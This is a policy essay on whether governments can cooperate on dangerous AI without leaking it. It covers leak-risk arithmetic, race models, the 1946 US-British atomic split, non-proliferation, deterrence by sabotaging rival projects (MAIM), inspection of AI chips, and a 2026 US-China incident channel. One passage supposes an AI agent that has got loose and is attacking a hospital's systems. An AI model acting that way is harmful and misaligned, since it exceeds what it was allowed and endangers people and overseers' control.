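American companies can't keep a method secret if Chinese companies publish it, so a government that wants secrecy to work needs other governments to join in. But once it tells a partner what to keep secret, the partner's ministers, engineers and contractors know it too and could leak it. A government that fears a hacker or rogue state will build superintelligence therefore has a reason to work alone.

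### How each partner adds to the risk

Suppose that every government with a copy of a dangerous model has a 5% chance of losing it in any given year, and that these chances are independent. With n partners, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.95^n.

If each government independently has a 5% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 10% for two governments, 23% for five and 40% for ten. Over ten years, the chance is 40% for one government and 92% for five.

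The 5% figure is invented, and real partners are not equally careful. If four of them each have a 1% chance of a leak and the fifth has a 20% chance, the combined chance is again 23%, nearly all from the fifth. So who joins matters more than how many join. Common security rules could also cancel out the extra risk. If each of the five cut its chance to 1%, the combined chance would be 4.9%, slightly less than the 5% for one government alone.

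A partner left out may also build a model of its own. If five separate projects each have a 5% chance of a leak, there is the same 23% chance that at least one of them leaks something dangerous. Working alone therefore lowers the overall risk of theft only if the excluded governments would not build anything worth stealing themselves.

### What rivals do when they can see each other

Governments that don't work together may race instead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

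Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, neither gains by cutting corners, so both take full precautions. If each knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/2, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. If each knows both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the other team, up to a maximum of 1.

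Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. A leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.75, which means a 25% chance of disaster. If it can also see its rival's capability, it lowers its safety level to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. But if the rival's capability were only 0.4, a leader that could see this would take full precautions.

Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

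| Race | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bitter rivals (e = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five bitter rivals (e = 1, µ = 2) | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two milder rivals (e = 0.5, µ = 2) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two milder rivals who gain more by cutting corners (e = 0.5, µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More information usually makes the race more dangerous, except in the last row. The number of teams matters at least as much. Merging five bitter rivals into two lowers the risk from 67% to 42% when everyone knows everything, so a fear of leaks that keeps states apart also adds risk. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

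This model doesn't include leaks. Stealing a rival's methods would change capabilities, unlike learning how far the rival has progressed. If a theft cut the leader's advantage from 0.8 to 0.2 and both sides knew it, the chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 80%. States therefore have a reason to guard their methods even from a rival they exchange progress reports with.

The results also depend on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a probability. If state 1 leads state 2 by a margin d, it wins with probability

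1 / (1 + exp(−m·d)),

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.3, a state has a 57% chance of winning if m is 1, 86% if m is 6, and almost 100% if m is 20. In their main numerical example, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above about 6. Below that, states gain too little by cutting corners against a close rival, and they still benefit from finding out when a rival is far behind.

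The case for hiding progress from rivals depends on small leads being decisive. They haven't been so far in the AI industry, where DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months and OpenAI stayed in business. A superintelligence that quickly improved itself might make a small lead decisive, and anyone who expects that has more reason to fear openness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's work can cause a disaster too. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. In their formula for states that know nothing about their capabilities, safety falls by up to 45% when enmity is 0.9 and the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's. This is worrying for anyone who expects many small builders, since a builder with no chance of winning could still cause an accident.

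The paper uses the Cold War to illustrate the effects of information. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States couldn't check the claim, feared it was behind, and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had over 1,000. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and didn't set off a race. These cases fit the model but are too few to test it, and the United States had other reasons to build missiles.

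A hidden rival may also not exist. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support work on the atomic bomb, later said he would have done nothing for it if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. Fear of a lone hacker or rogue state could similarly push the leading AI developers to hurry. If governments could establish together that no such builder was close, those developers would have one less reason to do so.

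### How Congress cut off Britain

The United States once broke up a partnership on a dangerous technology, partly for fear of leaks. In August 1943, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed at Quebec to pool their work on the atomic bomb and to tell nobody else about it without each other's consent. Britain sent about two dozen scientists to Los Alamos. In September 1944, the two leaders secretly agreed to continue the partnership after the war.

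A year later Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with evidence of a spy ring. One of its members was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the joint project in Canada and had given the Soviets samples of uranium. The story became public in February 1946, while the Senate was working on an atomic energy bill, and British police arrested Nunn May in March. On 1 August President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred officials from giving any other country, including Britain, information about making nuclear weapons.

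The spy case strengthened the supporters of tight control, but many in Congress wanted an American monopoly anyway. Most of them also didn't know what Roosevelt had promised when they ended the partnership, because the partners had kept the terms secret. Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, later told Churchill that if he had seen the Quebec agreement, there would have been no such law.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952, after repeating much work that its scientists had helped the Americans do. By then the Soviet Union had the bomb too. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945.

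Britain and the United States were discussing a closer partnership when Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and the talks collapsed. That autumn Bruno Pontecorvo, another physicist from the British programme, fled to the Soviet Union. Donald Maclean, a diplomat who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, did the same in May 1951.

Fuchs is the best evidence that partners bring spies with them, since the British had vouched for him. But Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviets, were Americans, so the project would have leaked even without British scientists. The Act also came a year too late to stop the worst leaks.

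Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet launch of Sputnik had alarmed the American public. Congress then changed the law so that officials could share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" by itself. Britain was the only ally that had shown it could build the weapons without help. On 3 July 1958 the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which restored full cooperation after almost twelve years and is still in force.

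In codebreaking, by contrast, Britain and the United States signed an agreement in March 1946, within days of Nunn May's arrest, to share almost everything they learned from foreign communications. The agreement survived the spy scandals and grew into the Five Eyes alliance with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Each side had listening posts and skills that the other lacked, whereas many Americans in 1946 thought Britain had little left to teach them about atomic bombs. Fear of leaks seems to deter cooperation most when a government believes it doesn't need its partner.

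### Keeping everyone else out

Rivals can also cooperate because they fear a technology will spread. The United States and the Soviet Union didn't share bomb designs, but both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. In 1967 they presented identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for help with peaceful nuclear power. The nuclear powers promised not to help anyone else get the bomb.

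In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty isn't the only reason, since many countries also rely on American protection, but it shows that two hostile states can keep a weapon from others for decades without telling each other how to make it.

Rival states can even share intelligence. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, and diplomatic pressure made South Africa abandon the test. The tip gave away little beyond what Soviet satellites could see. South Africa still continued its weapons programme and built six bombs in secret.

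In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to treat AI similarly. They argue that every country has an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, whatever it thinks of its rivals. They propose mostly familiar measures: tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and blocking malicious requests.

None of this requires a government to reveal how its best models work, so the leak problem is much smaller than in a joint laboratory. But the nuclear treaty protected a position that the United States and the Soviet Union both already held, whereas American chip controls are aimed mainly at China, whose help any worldwide system would need. Chinese companies also gain customers and influence by giving away their models' weights. Beijing might agree to keep a dangerous future model from terrorists, but it is less likely to help Washington track chips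 that Washington doesn't want China to have.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the great powers to trust each other. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others with AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps starting with hidden cyberattacks that spoil its training runs and, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. Rivals would have reason to do this whether they expected the project to succeed or to run out of control, and knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

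The main difficulty is that each side has to know what the other is building. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a training run for a superintelligence may look like one for the next chatbot. Suppose that rivals have a 70% chance of noticing a dangerous project in time and that their sabotage works 70% of the time. The project still has a 51% chance of finishing, and an ambitious government might accept those odds. If the rivals' chance of noticing rises to 95%, the project's chance falls to about a third. Poor information can also lead rivals to attack a harmless project.

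Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend making data centres more transparent and agreeing in advance on how a conflict would escalate, but they acknowledge that surveillance of rival projects has no neat technical solution. Securing a laboratory against thieves also makes it harder for a rival government to watch, while letting the rival look inside gives its spies a better chance to copy what they see. The measures that keep model weights from a rogue state can therefore weaken deterrence between the great powers.

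Sabotage also tends to delay a programme rather than end it. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer program that had wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant in Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced the machines, and copies of the program spread to computers around the world, where other hackers could study it. A state that lost a training run could restart from a saved copy of the weights, perhaps in a building its rivals didn't know about.

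MAIM would work better against some rogue states than against a superpower, because a rogue state might have only one large cluster. But the great powers would have to agree on the target, or at least not interfere with each other. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme and sounded out the Soviet Union about it. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The threat of sabotage is useless against a lone hacker, because nobody can sabotage a project they haven't found, and once they have found it, the police can shut it down.

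Security specialists do not agree on what would keep relations between states stable once AI is powerful, according to *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior figures in the field. None of the interviewees claimed to know the best course.

### What rivals can safely share

Even cooperation on safety can reveal secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists this among four risks. Joint research might also make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than the leader, or give one side a chance to plant a hidden flaw in something that both will use.

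Some safety work is risky to share. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it better behaved but also more useful, so a partner who learns the technique gets a better product. Testers who check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon need to know the correct answers, and a government won't want to give those to a rival.

Bucknall and colleagues think cooperation is more suitable on shared protocols and on ways to verify that the other side is keeping an agreement. Both sides have to understand a verification tool before they can trust it, so there is less point in keeping it secret. The paper compares the risks of cooperation in different areas but doesn't measure the benefits, so it doesn't settle where governments should begin.

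Two governments can also cooperate without sharing a laboratory, by adopting the same rule and carrying it out separately, which exposes almost nothing. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither government had to give the other access to its computers.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes shared limited nuclear information while keeping the rest secret. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of Permissive Action Links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, in the early 1960s. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and a safer Soviet arsenal made Americans safer too. In 1988 scientists from each country measured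 a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, which helped both governments ratify limits on underground tests two years later.

Later arms treaties allowed inspectors to visit missile bases. Under the New START treaty of 2010, an inspector could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory using only agreed cameras and sensors, and the country being observed could inspect the aircraft before the flight.

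AI is harder to inspect in this way. Inspectors can count chips much as they count warheads, but to find out what the chips are computing they may have to look at code, and they can memorise any good ideas they see there. Barnett also warns that governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or secret research programmes. Even an honest state couldn't prove that it had no hidden programme without opening the places where one might be.

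He describes one check that reveals almost nothing. If tools for monitoring the chips proved untrustworthy, states could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the chips were unpowered. An inspector learns nothing about a model from a machine that isn't running. Nobody could use the chips for medicine, business or anything else in the meantime, so states would probably accept this only in an emergency.

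### The line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started with something much smaller. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are almost the same except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". The American term again loosely means AI in general.

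*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He said America is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

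Governments still have to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other computer systems in either country. Both governments would first need laws that make their companies report such events, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. Triolo said that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

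An accident is fairly safe to report. If an American AI agent has got loose and is attacking a Chinese hospital, Washington can send China the addresses it is attacking from without explaining how anyone trained it. Reporting a discovery to a rival is riskier. Washington could tell Britain about the new encryption weaknesses, but giving China the same details would have helped its codebreakers as well as its defenders. So states are likely to use the channel to report accidents that both sides want to stop, and much less likely to use it to report a new capability that one side hopes to use.

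In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would take the dialogue further when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he listed its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up the direct line for serious incidents. Sharing ways to test models would go further than a hotline, but it would also raise the worry about revealing what to test for.

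After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That is broader than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons but vaguer, and neither side can easily check it. It is unclear whether the incident channel is working yet.

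Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department issued its new rule on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, while Xi called for more communication about AI's safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The two governments were thus restricting technology and discussing safety in the same week. These can be compatible, since the Americans and Soviets did both for most of the Cold War.

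Neither the dialogue nor the channel is designed to find small builders, but an incident line would help if a lone hacker's AI attacked both countries and each suspected the other. That alone could make it worth having, because a government that mistakes a hobbyist's accident for an enemy attack might start a war.

### What America's allies get

Governments can see even friendly countries as leak risks. The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's best models covered citizens of allied countries too. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the November chip rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. In effect, Washington treats a Singaporean company as a greater risk than an American company in Singapore.

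Britain has had closer access than most countries. Its AI Security Institute has tested some of the strongest American models, and its cyber agency heard about the encryption weaknesses early. This looks more like the 1946 intelligence partnership than that year's nuclear ban, probably for the same reason, since British testers have skills that American companies and officials find useful.

Allies can also use a model without holding a copy. From the 1950s the United States kept nuclear warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war, but American soldiers guarded them, and from the 1960s many of the warheads had the locks that Bucknall and colleagues describe. Similarly, an American company can run a model on its own servers and let an allied ministry send it questions. A spy in the ministry could steal answers, perhaps enough to train an imitation, but not the weights. In the earlier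 calculation, adding partners on these terms would hardly increase the chance of losing the model itself.

This would make the allies dependent on models that others can switch off. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, no foreign government could have kept them running. An ally that wants a model nobody else can switch off has to build its own, as Britain decided to do with the atomic bomb in 1947, or download one from China.
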